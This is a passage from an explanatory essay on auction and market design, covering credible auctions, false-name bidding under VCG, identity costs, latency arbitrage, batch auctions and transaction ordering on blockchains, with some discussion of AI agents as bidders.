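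This isn't enough on its own, because the auctioneer can pose as several extra bidders. Suppose it adds commitments to fake bids of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If Ada turns out to have bid 7.50 and Cy 4, the auctioneer opens the first three and leaves the 8 and the 9 closed, so Ada pays 7 instead of the 5 she would have paid under the reserve. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who leaves a commitment closed and give the money to the winner.

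A large enough fine makes cheating unprofitable if high values are rare enough, as in distributions whose tails are no heavier than exponential. With somewhat heavier tails, the auctioneer can gain only a small fraction by cheating. For some regular distributions, no fine is enough. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) extends the full guarantee to many heavier-tailed distributions by having bidders publish their commitments on a public channel, so the auctioneer can't make its fake bids depend on the real ones. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later work extends the method to some sales with several winners, such as identical items for buyers who want one each, and shows where it stops working.

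These auctions avoid the trilemma by taking two rounds and assuming that nobody has enough computing power to open a commitment as a different bid, so the guarantee fails if the cryptography is broken. They are also less simple, because deposits, fines and the choice of whether to open a bid all add to the attack surface, and the designer has to decide what happens when a bidder disappears after the first round.

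### Where simple rules fall short

Transparency can help colluders. Suppose Ada and Bo agree that Bo will stay out of the auction for the painting. In a sealed first-price auction, Ada then needs to bid only 4.10 to beat Cy. Bo can secretly bid 4.20, win the painting and gain 4.80. If a clock shows who is still bidding, Ada sees Bo break the agreement and stays in until the price reaches 10, so he gains nothing by cheating her. A sealed second-price auction also protects their agreement, because Ada can safely bid 10 from the start. Simultaneous auctions can make collusion even easier by letting bidders signal to each other through their bids. Akbarpour and Li mention collusion as one justification for keeping a winner's identity secret, because cartel members have more reason to cheat each other when nobody can see who did it.

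Obvious strategy-proofness gives only weak protection against such groups. Li proved that no group can depart from honest play and make every member strictly better off within the mechanism. The first member to depart can't gain, because the best result of departing is no better than the worst result of honest play. But if Bo quits the clock auction early, Ada pays 4 instead of 9 and can give him 2 afterwards, so both end up ahead. Li's model rules this out by assuming that participants can't pay or harm each other after the mechanism ends.

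Many problems have no obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy each own a flat and would prefer either of the others' flats to their own. Top trading cycles, a standard method, finds the best swaps and makes honesty a dominant strategy. But someone must reveal a preference first. If Ada goes first and truthfully names Bo's flat, Bo and Cy may swap and leave her with her own, whereas she might get Cy's flat by falsely naming it. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying. The same argument applies to whoever goes first, and Li used it to prove that no obviously strategy-proof version exists for three or more owners.

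School admissions have a similar problem. Under deferred acceptance, schools provisionally hold the applicants with the highest priority, and those they reject apply to their next choice. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the students. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that for some sets of school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism produces the same assignments. Zhu and colleagues tested a case where one does, by asking AI students in turn whether a given school was their favourite among those left. Claude 3.5 Haiku still made mistakes in 8% of its decisions. When the models submitted ordinary ranked lists, explaining that a rejection only passes the student on to the next choice cut their average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. A designer who can't use an obviously strategy-proof mechanism may therefore get much of the benefit by explaining why honest ranking is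 safe.

Simple rules can also shift complexity to the bidders or the operator. Suppose the seller of the portrait and the landscape replaces VCG with two separate second-price auctions. Dee still values the pair at 12 and has no use for one painting alone. If her rivals bid 3 for the portrait and 8 for the landscape, she can win both and gain 1 by bidding 4 and 9. If they bid 7 and 8, the same bids win her only the landscape, and she loses 8. Each auction is simple, but to bid well Dee now has to predict her rivals' bids, which she didn't need to do under VCG. Sometimes the operator handles the complexity instead. In the US incentive auction, television stations only had to accept or refuse a falling price, while software worked out which of them could share the airwaves.

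### How to test whether simple formats are exploited less

The experiments on obvious strategy-proofness measured how often participants failed to play their best strategy, not how much a very capable participant can gain by exploiting the format. To measure that, researchers could sell the same goods under each of the four formats to AI agents whose only instruction is to make a profit. The agents would need to be able to contact each other, question the operator and act before and after the sale. If they could only bid, the test would leave out most of the attack surface, and a format might seem to have removed complexity that it had only moved outside the bidding.

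The researchers would compare each agent's profit with that of an honest bidder with the same value, then repeat the sales with more capable agents. If simple formats leave less to attack, the gap should be smaller under a posted price than in a simultaneous auction, and it should grow more slowly as agents improve. The view would be wrong if agents made as much from side deals and resale under simple formats as from elaborate bidding under complicated ones.

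Evidence from existing markets is harder to interpret, because sellers tend to use simple formats for simple goods. Online advertising offers a better comparison, because the goods and many of the bidders stayed the same when the format changed. Ferreira and Weinberg note that major exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because buyers wanted more transparency. Researchers could use records from before and after the switch to test whether the operators' hidden gains fell by more than the bidders' cost of working out how much to bid.

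## Whether one participant can gain by posing as several

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy under VCG assumes that each participant bids under only one name. Economists call a bid placed under an additional identity a false-name bid. Where a second identity requires only a second email address, false-name bidding is one of the easiest strategies outside the proof's assumptions to use.

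### Two ways to profit from a second name

Suppose a seller again offers the portrait and the landscape under VCG. Dee bids 8 for the pair and has no use for one alone. Ivy values each painting at 5 and the pair at 10. If she bids honestly under her own name, she wins both and pays 8, the value Dee loses by not getting the pair, so Ivy gains 2.

Now suppose Ivy registers two names, bidding 5 for the portrait under one and 5 for the landscape under the other. Her bids total 10 and beat Dee's 8. Without the first name, the highest total value the other bidders could get is Dee's 8. With it, they get 5, which is the second name's bid for the landscape. Ivy therefore pays 8 − 5 = 3 under the first name and, by the same calculation, 3 under the second. She gets the same paintings for 6 instead of 8 because, when VCG calculates the payment for one of her names, it counts the other name as a separate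 bidder.

Jon values each painting at only 3. He should lose to Dee, since the pair is worth 6 to him and 8 to her. Suppose instead that he registers two names and each bids 8 for one painting. Without the first name, the best total is 8, from either Dee or the second name. When the first name takes part, the others still get 8, from the second name. The first name therefore pays 8 − 8 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for the second.

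| Bidder | Bids | Wins | Pays | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy, one name | 5 for each painting | both | 8 | 2 |
| Ivy, two names | 5 and 5 | both | 3 + 3 | 4 |
| Jon, one name | 3 for each painting | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Jon, two names | 8 and 8 | both | 0 + 0 | 6 |

Jon's trick works however little he values the paintings, and the seller earns nothing. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) gives a similar example with two broadband licences. A company that would pay at most $4 billion loses to a rival that values the pair at $8 billion. But the company can win both for $2 billion by bidding $8 billion for each licence under a different name.

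Both tricks can go wrong. Suppose Ivy's only rival would pay 4 for either painting but wants just one. Under her own name, Ivy wins both and pays 4. Under two names, she pays 4 for each painting, or 8 in total, because removing either name would let the rival take a painting. Similarly, if someone else bids 7 for the portrait, Jon's first name has to pay 7, which is more than the 6 that both paintings are worth to him. A bidder who can use several names therefore needs to predict its rivals, a skill that a dominant strategy was supposed to make useless.

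### Mechanisms that make a second name useless

In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call a mechanism false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is a dominant strategy even for a participant who could use several names. They prove that no false-name-proof auction for multiple goods can always give the goods to those who value them most.

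We can see why from the numbers above. Suppose an auction always picks the most valuable allocation. Dee bids 8 for the pair, and two separate people bid 5 for one painting each. Those two win, and the auction can't charge either of them more than about 3 without giving them a reason to bid lower, because a bid slightly above 3 would also have won and nobody pays more than they bid. Ivy can submit the same two bids under two names, so the auction can't charge her more than about 6 for both paintings without giving her a reason to split. But then a bidder who values each painting at 3.5 can claim to value each at 5, win both for about 6 and gain about 1, although Dee values the pair more. An auction that always picks the most valuable allocation therefore can't prevent both splitting and lying.

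VCG resists false names when the goods are substitutes, but Yokoo and colleagues add that the bids must fit this pattern as well as the true values. If one bidder irrationally submits a bid like Dee's, another may profit from using a second name. A seller who relies on the condition therefore has to reject bids that break it.

The simplest false-name-proof mechanism for goods of any kind is the Set mechanism, which sells everything as one bundle in a second-price auction. Bidding under a second name can't help, because another bid for the bundle can only raise the price. But the bundle always goes to one bidder, even when splitting it would produce more value. In the first VCG example, where Eli valued the portrait at 7, Fay the landscape at 8 and Dee the pair at 12, Dee would get both paintings, for a total value of 12 instead of the possible 15. In the worst case, with m goods, the mechanism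 achieves only 1/m of the best total value.

Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, proved that other false-name-proof mechanisms can't do much better. None can guarantee more than

$$\frac{2}{m+1}$$

of the best total value, which is 67% for two goods and 18% for ten. The theorem covers mechanisms that don't use chance and that treat all goods and bidders alike. It also assumes that a bidder who wins everything still does so after the seller adds a good that nobody else wants.

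The worst case has one bidder who offers 10 for all m goods, one who offers just under 10 for the first good, and one who offers just under 5 for each of the others. Under the theorem's conditions, the first bidder must get everything. Suppose there are two goods, a portrait and a landscape, and a bidder who offers 4.9 for the landscape won it. That bidder would pay at most 4.9, and because the mechanism treats the goods alike, the portrait could sell for the same price. Someone who values only the portrait, at 9.9, should lose to the offer of 10, but could then pose as two bidders and win both paintings for at most 9.8. Giving everything to the first bidder achieves a total of 10, while the best possible total is close to 10 + 5(m − 1) = 5(m + 1).

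Iwasaki and colleagues also designed a mechanism that reaches the bound when each bidder wants only one particular good or set of goods. Roughly, the bidder who wants everything wins if its bid is at least twice the second-highest bid for a single good. Otherwise the two highest single-good bidders win, and each pays at least half of the bid for everything. If Dee bids 8 for everything, a bidder who wins under two false names pays at least 4 under each, so splitting can't bring the total below 8. But the mechanism never has more than two winners. According to *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012), if bidders can also withdraw some of their bids after the result, the best possible guarantee falls to 1/m, which the Set mechanism already achieves.

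A designer who cares about total value may therefore do better to keep VCG and tolerate some splitting. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta proved that when one bidder uses false names, any equilibrium of VCG still achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best total, where α is the largest factor by which owning some goods can raise the extra value of another. If α is 2, the guarantee is one third, which is better than 2/(m + 1) when there are more than five goods. There is no guarantee with a bidder like Dee, for whom one painting is worthless without the other. The result also applies only to total value, not to the seller's revenue.

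A large market also does not, by itself, protect against false identities. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies a mechanism for exchanging bundles of goods in which any one report has almost no effect on prices once the market is large. ("Sybil" is the computer-security term for a false identity.) Nag proved that owners lose the incentive to lie only if every owner's share of the identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. An owner who keeps 10% of the identities still influences prices.

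### Putting a price on names

The theory of false-name bids mostly treats a second name as free, while ordinary mechanism design in effect treats it as infinitely expensive. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study costs between these extremes. In their example, participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of names they register, and each name costs 0.1. If the other participants have registered three names in total, a participant nets 2.4 with one name and 3.8 with two. The most profitable number is 14, which nets about 6.8.

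In the painting auctions, using a second name adds 2 to Ivy's gain and 6 to Jon's, so a fee for the second name must exceed 2 to deter Ivy and 6 to deter Jon. Jon's gain is the full value of the goods to him, so the fee has to grow with that value. If the paintings were spectrum licences worth billions, the fee would have to be billions.

The seller also can't tell which names are second names, so it has to charge everyone. A fee above 3 per name would keep Jon out, because he needs two names and gains nothing by entering honestly. But it would also keep out Eli and Fay, who gained 3 each in the first VCG example.

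A refundable deposit is easier on honest bidders, who get it back. It deters splitting only if the seller has a fair chance of proving that two names share an owner. If that chance is q, and the seller takes back the goods and keeps a deposit D when it succeeds, a cheat with a possible gain of G is deterred only if

$$qD>(1-q)G.$$

With a 10% chance of proof, Jon's deposits would have to exceed 54, nine times what the paintings are worth to him.

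A cheat may also pay less per name than the designer intended. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, examined systems that require a resource, such as a phone number, for each account. If a resource costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has a further cost c of its own, then g accounts cost

$$K\lceil g/m\rceil+gc\quad\text{instead of}\quad g(K+c),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. They applied this to published prices from 2013 and 2014 for verifying Google accounts, assuming that one SIM card could verify five. Sixty accounts with separate verifications would have cost $8.74. With shared SIM cards they cost between $2.02 and $5.38, depending on the price of a card.

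Raising the price of verification can make matters worse. In one case, honest users buy single verification codes while cheats buy SIM cards, so a more expensive code costs the cheats nothing extra. Limiting each number to three accounts removes the saving cheats get from reusing a SIM card, without raising the price for someone with one account, but it inconveniences people with good reasons to have several.

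Verifying a fake account still costs very little compared with the stakes of most auctions. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what it costs to verify fake accounts on more than 500 platforms, using prices from sellers who mass-produce them with banks of SIM cards. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) reports that verifications cost as little as 8 cents. Maleki and colleagues take averages of 26 cents for the US and 10 cents for the UK from the same index. A phone check at these prices would deter Jon only if the paintings were almost worthless.

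### Checking who is behind a name

A seller can try to limit each participant to one name instead of charging for names. Governments that sell spectrum can ask a few companies for ownership records, but an online market can't investigate millions of small traders. Maleki and colleagues cite John Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a distributed system can't in general stop one participant from presenting several.

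A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person with no other credential from the same issuer. It need not reveal who the person is. Some schemes issue credentials only to people who turn up in person, which stops a program from generating thousands but doesn't stop people from renting theirs out. Jon needs only one extra name and gains 6 from it, so he can offer a friend 5 to use their credential, which is genuine and passes every check. The second name therefore costs whatever the cheapest lender charges, and that price needn't rise with the value of the paintings.

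AI agents make credential renting harder to detect. If people routinely let agents bid for them, a person who has delegated bidding looks much like one who has rented a credential to the agent's operator. The two cases differ in who keeps the paintings and the profit, which the auctioneer doesn't observe.

Identifiers for the agents themselves don't prevent one owner from posing as several participants. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 12 systems and standards through which AI agents find, hire and pay each other. They note that registries tie an agent's identity to a cryptographic key, which shows that the same key holder has returned but doesn't stop the owner from registering another agent. One remedy is to count money instead of names. Kleros, an online arbitration service, selects jurors in proportion to the money they have staked, so dividing a fixed stake among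 ten names doesn't increase the owner's influence. This works for votes and juries, but it gives richer participants more influence. It doesn't fix the problem in VCG, where Ivy gains from the way the rules calculate payments.

Bans and reputations are also weaker against software than against people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a developer can copy, restart or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans one version, the developer can return with another whose parameters differ by 1%, and there is no accepted standard for when a modified agent counts as a new one.

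There is much better evidence that false accounts are cheap than that AI agents use them to manipulate auctions. The Cambridge index records what sellers charge, and Maleki and colleagues calculate what an attack would cost, but neither includes an observed case of an agent splitting its bid. Still, a strategist wouldn't have to invent the technique, which has been in the economics literature for more than 20 years. It would have to recognise an auction where the technique is profitable and predict the rival bids well enough to avoid a loss.

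### Copies of one model

Suppose Kim and Lou are separate people who each use a copy of the same AI model to bid. Yokoo and colleagues add up the gains of all the names that one bidder controls. By that standard Kim and Lou are two participants, because neither shares in the other's profit. (If they agree to share it, they have made a side deal.)

But copies can sometimes produce the result of a false-name bid without a common owner or any communication. Suppose two copies, Kim and Lou, each want one item. Kim values only the portrait and Lou only the landscape, each at 3, and Dee again bids 8 for the pair. Each copy considers bidding 3, which is honest, or 8. The table shows Kim's gain first and Lou's second.

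| | Lou's copy bids 3 | Lou's copy bids 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's copy bids 3 | 0, 0 | 3, −2 |
| Kim's copy bids 8 | −2, 3 | 3, 3 |

Honesty is still a dominant strategy, because Kim's copy does at least as well by bidding 3 whatever Lou's copy does. If both copies reason this way, they both lose to Dee. But a copy might reason that identical software with mirror-image instructions will reach the same decision. It would then compare only the two cases in which the bids match, and choose 8. Both copies would win and pay nothing, as Jon's two names did. Whether an AI model reasons like this is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models.

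Whether to count copies as one participant therefore depends on what the count is for. If the concern is who collects the profit, it makes sense to limit each owner to one account. Allowing only one account per model would exclude nearly everyone who uses a popular model. But separate owners aren't enough when a mechanism relies on independent judgements. Sun and colleagues warn that agents with the same model, prompts or data sources can make the same mistakes, so a committee of nine copies may provide little more evidence than one.

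### Resisting false names and collusion together

A mechanism that protects against false names may not protect against separate participants who collude, and the reverse is also true. Having both protections is hard, as referral auctions show. The seller in these auctions knows only a few buyers, who can invite others, who can then invite more. Each invitation creates a competitor, so the mechanism has to reward buyers for inviting, and a buyer may be able to collect extra rewards by inviting a false identity.

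Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*, compare nine designs, including their own. Four resist false identities, and only a modified version of their own also resists collusion. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) proves that a referral auction can't guarantee any share of the best total value if it resists false identities, never runs a deficit and never leaves a participant worse off. This result applies to deterministic rules, and Zhang and colleagues avoid it by choosing the winner partly at random.

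Suppose four buyers in a chain, each invited by the one before, value an item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each buyer after the first wins with a probability equal to the amount by which their bid exceeds the highest earlier bid. If everyone bids their true value, the third buyer wins with probability 0.2 and the fourth with probability 0.6. The second can't win, and the first wins with the remaining probability of 0.2. A winner other than the first pays the average of their own bid and the highest earlier one, and the first buyer receives this payment as a referral reward. On average, the winner values the item at 0.72. Under several earlier designs, the first buyer would have kept the item, at a value of 0.2.

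The fourth buyer pays 0.7 with probability 0.6, or 0.42 on average. Suppose she inserts a false name that bids 0.7 just before her own bid of 1. Each name then wins with probability 0.3, and they pay 0.55 and 0.85. The average payment is 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.42, and her total chance of winning is still 0.6. In general, a step from a bid of x to a bid of y costs

$$(y-x)\cdot\frac{x+y}{2}=\frac{y^2-x^2}{2}$$

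on average, so dividing one step into several changes nothing.

For other networks, the mechanism arranges the buyers in a random order that respects who depends on whom for an invitation. It also charges the first buyer an extra amount, which is the seller's only revenue. To resist collusion, that charge must be based on bids from buyers who are connected to the first buyer only through the seller, and so couldn't have colluded with that buyer. If all the buyers belong to one network of acquaintances, there are no such bids and the seller earns nothing. Even with this restriction, the proof treats the members of a cartel as valuing the item equally.

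### Measuring what a second name is worth

Researchers could test the danger by selling pairs of goods under VCG to AI agents that can open extra accounts at a set price. Some rivals should want only the pair, as Dee does, and others should treat the goods as substitutes, so that splitting sometimes loses money. The researchers would then raise the value of the goods while keeping the account price fixed, and compare each agent's profit with that of an honest bidder with the same values. If more capable agents split only when it is profitable, and their extra profit grows with the value of the goods, no fixed fee will be enough to deter splitting. If they misjudge their rivals so often that splitting loses money on average, a modest fee may be enough.

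A second set of sales could test copies of the same model by giving bidders like Kim and Lou separate owners and no way to communicate. Both would use the same model in half the sales and different models in the other half. If only the pairs using the same model bid above their values together, a check on ownership would miss the problem. For personhood credentials, we still need to know what people charge to lend one for a single auction. A seller could compare that price with the gain from bidding under a second name before deciding whether the credential offers enough protection.

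## Whether being faster can pay when the rules ignore time

The proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy treats all bids as simultaneous, so the outcome depends on the bids themselves and not on how quickly anyone sent them. It also assumes that the item's value stays the same between the bid and the result. Most stock exchanges satisfy neither condition, because they handle messages one at a time, in order of arrival, while the value of what people are trading keeps changing.

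### How a stale offer loses money

A modern exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, each open until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Suppose a share in a stock index fund is worth 100. Mona, a market maker (a trader who is always ready to deal), offers to buy at 99.99 and sell at 100.01. She earns 0.01 each time an investor accepts either offer.

Now the price of index futures jumps in Chicago, and the fund is worth 100.05. Every trading firm sees this at almost the same moment. Mona's offer to sell at 100.01 is out of date, so she sends a message to cancel it. At the same time, Ned and three other traders send messages to accept it. If Mona's message arrives first, no trade happens. If one of the others arrives first, its sender gains 0.04 at her expense.

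Economists call this latency arbitrage. The winner had no private information and no better forecast than anyone else. If all five firms are equally fast, chance decides whose message arrives first, and Mona loses four times out of five. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and processes orders one after another. They estimated that the race to exploit price gaps between index futures and index funds was alone worth about $75 million a year.

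Investors end up paying for these races. Let h be Mona's margin on each investor's trade (here 0.01) and J the size of a jump (0.05). In a given period there are a investor trades and b jumps, and N firms are equally fast. Mona could stop making offers and race to take other people's instead, so she will keep going only if she earns as much as a racer does:

$$a h-\frac{N-1}{N}\,b\,(J-h)\;=\;\frac{1}{N}\,b\,(J-h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a h=b\,(J-h).$$

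The investors' payments equal the total prize from all the races. With four investor trades for every jump, the investors pay 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which is what the winner of one race gains. If there were no races and Mona had no other costs, competition would push her margin towards zero.

The firms don't keep the prize either. Suppose two of them, Mona and Ned, compete for races worth a total of 10 a day, and faster equipment costs 3 a day. The table shows Mona's profit first and Ned's second.

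| | Ned stays slow | Ned buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mona stays slow | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Mona buys speed | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does better by buying speed, whatever the other does, so both buy it and finish with 2 instead of 5. Making everyone faster doesn't shrink the prize, because somebody still comes first. Firms have therefore paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space for their computers inside the exchange's building.

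### Counting the races

For years, nobody knew how much money these races involved, because ordinary market data record completed trades but not the messages that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used a legal request to the London Stock Exchange to obtain every message that traders sent about the 350 largest UK companies over nine weeks in 2015, together with the exchange's replies. The exchange sends a failure notice when someone tries to take or cancel an offer that has already gone, so a cluster of these notices around a trade is evidence of a race.

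Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly after the first losing one, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed their order.

These races made up about 22% of trading volume. The average prize was about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But the prizes add up to roughly 53p for every £10,000 traded outside the races. Investors were paying a little over £3 per £10,000 to trade immediately, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut that cost by 17%. Applied to stock markets worldwide, their estimates imply a total of about $5 billion a year.

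Six firms won 82% of the races and took about 80% of the offers that were taken. Traders outside those six had posted 58% of the offers that the winners took, so the fast firms were gaining largely at the expense of slower ones.

The winner of these races leads by only a few millionths of a second, so a large AI model would be far too slow to take part. The programs that win follow simple rules, which some firms build directly into hardware. A superhuman strategist could still help its owner before the race by working out which price movements predict which others or by designing faster circuits.

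### Clearing orders in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges use batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them all at one price. The exchange finds the price at which supply matches demand. If there isn't enough to fill every bid at exactly that price, the exchange divides what is left among those bids in proportion to their size, so an earlier bid has no priority over a later one.

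Batching helps Mona in two ways. It usually gives her time to cancel. Suppose Ned is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than she is. His lead matters only if the news arrives so near the end of the interval that his message gets in and hers doesn't. If a lead is δ and the interval is τ, the chance of this is

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right),$$

which here is one in a thousand.

Even when Mona is too late, she gets a fair price in a batch auction if several other traders have seen the same news in time, because they have to outbid each other. The price rises to about 100.05, whereas on a continuous exchange the first of them buys at 100.01 before anyone can offer more. A trader can still buy cheaply in the auction only if no one else reacts before it.

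With batching, it no longer matters which of two orders in the same interval arrived first. But batching doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy, because a trader whose order is large enough to move the clearing price may still gain by asking for less than it wants.

### What waiting costs

Between auctions nobody can trade, and no new price appears. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, considers this delay the main drawback of batching. If the interval is too long, prices go stale, and if it is too short, some of the speed race returns. Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu showed in 2017 that the best frequency depends on how news arrives. If news comes on a schedule, one auction for each announcement is ideal. If it comes at random, auctions should be far more frequent than the news, because traders otherwise have to wait to respond.

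Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang published a study of the change in 2026. By Aldridge's account, they found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, that their prices reflected information better, and that investors bid them up. Large companies' share prices became only marginally more efficient. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

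Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, judged the same switch less favourably. They studied the 100 largest companies in Taiwan and matched each with a similar company in South Korea, where the rules stayed the same. They did this to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, which had begun at almost the same time.

| Measure | Change after the switch, relative to Korea |
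|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to price moves just after they trade | +36.4% |
| What market makers keep after those losses | −10.9% |
| What investors pay to trade at once | +5.1% |

The first row matches what the theory of latency arbitrage predicts. The second suggests that continuous trading also has a benefit, perhaps because market makers can sell unwanted shares sooner. The losses outweighed this benefit among the most heavily traded companies, but the two cancelled out among the least traded third, where investors paid about the same as before. Prices became more efficient on some measures and less efficient on others.

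The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even the least traded companies in Indriawan and colleagues' sample were among the country's 100 largest, so that study offers little evidence about the small companies for which Lee and colleagues found the clearest improvement. Batching may well suit large companies, whose shares attract the most races, better than small ones. Neither study tested Budish and colleagues' proposal, since Taiwan's interval was 50 times as long as the tenth of a second they proposed. When Taiwan shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, market quality improved overall, which suggests that much of the harm from batching came from the length of the wait.

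Exchanges have their own reason to prefer continuous trading, since they earn fees on every trade, including those made by the winners of races. The Taiwan Monthly, the Taiwanese exchange's magazine, reported after the switch that the number of orders had grown by nearly 50% and the value of trading by more than 80%. The pandemic and races probably each account for part of this growth.

In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous markets. ESMA's *Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019), a review by the EU's securities regulator, found that their share of trading on exchanges and similar venues rose from about 0.5% in January 2018 to 2.4% that August, then settled at around 1.7%. Much of the rise came when new EU limits suspended some hidden-order trading and traders looked for an alternative. The auctions last a tenth of a second on average. They begin when someone submits an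 order or when the system finds a possible match, whereas Budish and colleagues wanted them to run one after another.

ESMA worried that these auctions didn't set prices of their own. According to Aldridge, 99.9% of the orders were tied to prices on other markets, and about 80% of trades took place exactly halfway between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous market. An auction that takes its price from another market depends on that market, so the European experience shows that some traders like batches, but not what would happen if batches replaced continuous trading.

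### Slowing messages down

The US exchange IEX tried a different remedy, holding every incoming order for 350 millionths of a second. The delay doesn't change who wins a race between two messages. If Ned's order would have arrived 5 millionths of a second before Mona's cancellation, it still arrives first after both have waited.

The delay protects offers that the exchange itself updates. Mona can tell IEX to keep her offer in line with prices on other exchanges, and IEX makes those changes without the delay. Her price therefore moves from 100.01 to 100.05 while Ned's order is still waiting. This works only if a fixed formula can update the offer and the news already appears in other markets' prices.

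An exchange could protect more offers by delaying only the orders that accept them and letting cancellations through at once. Mona would then always have time to withdraw. But she could also withdraw after an ordinary investor had tried to accept her price, so displayed prices would be less dependable. Several exchanges have proposed various speed bumps, and Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on what to allow.

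### Deadlines

Speed also matters when an auction closes at a fixed time. On eBay, each bidder enters a maximum, and the site bids just enough for them to stay in the lead. The winner therefore pays about the second-highest maximum, as in a second-price auction. Suppose Ada values a painting at 10 and Bo values it at 9, but Bo enters 5 and raises his maximum only when somebody outbids him. If Ada enters 10 on the first day, Bo has time to go up to 9, so she pays about 9 and gains about 1. If she enters 10 in the last second, Bo has no time to respond, so she pays about 5 and gains about 5.

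Ada's bid is honest both times, but its timing changes what Bo bids, just as her lie about the forgery did. Bo could have protected himself by entering 9 at the start, so a late bid exploits a rival's mistake, even though the format was supposed to make such mistakes harmless to the rival. A well-informed bidder has another reason to wait, since others can infer from an early bid that the item is worth having.

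Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared eBay with Amazon's auctions of the time, where a late bid automatically extended the sale. People bid late much more often on eBay, and the GPT-4o bidders that Shah and colleagues tested under the two rules followed the same pattern. The extension gives Bo time to answer, so Ada no longer gains by bidding at the last moment. This remedy has few drawbacks, although the seller can't say in advance when the auction will end.

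### Queues for appointments

Many public offices give out appointments online to whoever books first. If an office releases ten at midnight, a program can take all ten within a second under invented names, and its owner can sell them. Checking names at the appointment doesn't stop this, because once the owner has found a customer, the program cancels the false booking and rebooks the slot in the customer's name before anyone else notices that it's free.

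Rustamdjan Hakimov and colleagues proposed a batch system in 2021. The office collects applications over a period such as a day and draws lots if there are too many. The reseller can still win slots under invented names, but it can't pass them on to customers, because a cancelled appointment goes into the next draw, where a customer has no better chance than anybody else. In the laboratory, resellers did well under the first-come rule but not under the batch rule.

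The rule about cancellations is as important as the lottery. If the office drew lots for new appointments but gave cancelled ones to the first person to ask, a reseller could enter hundreds of false names in the draw and then transfer the appointments it won as before. To stop people from wasting slots under false names, the office also needs to check applicants' identities when they apply.

### Choosing the order of transactions

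On public blockchains such as Ethereum, transactions wait in a shared pool until a participant called a block builder chooses which to include in a block and in what order. A block groups transactions as a batch auction does, but each can have a different price, so the builder's choice of order is worth money.

Suppose a trading program holds 60 dollars and 60 coins, and sets its prices so that dollars multiplied by coins always equals 3,600. Ola submits an order to spend 18 dollars. If hers is the only order, the program ends up with 78 dollars and about 46.2 coins, so she gets about 13.8 coins. But the builder sees her order before it executes, and places one order of its own ahead of hers and another behind it.

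| Order of execution | Dollars in the program | Coins in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 |
| Builder buys 10 coins for 12 dollars | 72 | 50 |
| Ola buys 10 coins for 18 dollars | 90 | 40 |
| Builder sells 10 coins for 18 dollars | 72 | 50 |

The builder gains 6 dollars, and Ola gets 10 coins instead of 13.8. She can limit her loss by refusing to accept fewer than 13 coins, for instance, but her order may then fail if the price moves for an innocent reason. Aldridge describes such profits as an institutional form of the front-running that batch auctions were designed to remove. Clearing every order in the block at one price would make their sequence irrelevant, but it wouldn't stop the builder from leaving some of them out.

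A faster connection lets a trader reach the front of the queue before its rivals, but it is of little use against the builder. The builder decides the sequence of orders and can put its own first after seeing everyone else's.

### The first reply

Speed can help a seller even when no rule rewards it, if buyers favour the first seller to answer. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents favoured the first proposal so strongly that a fast reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality.

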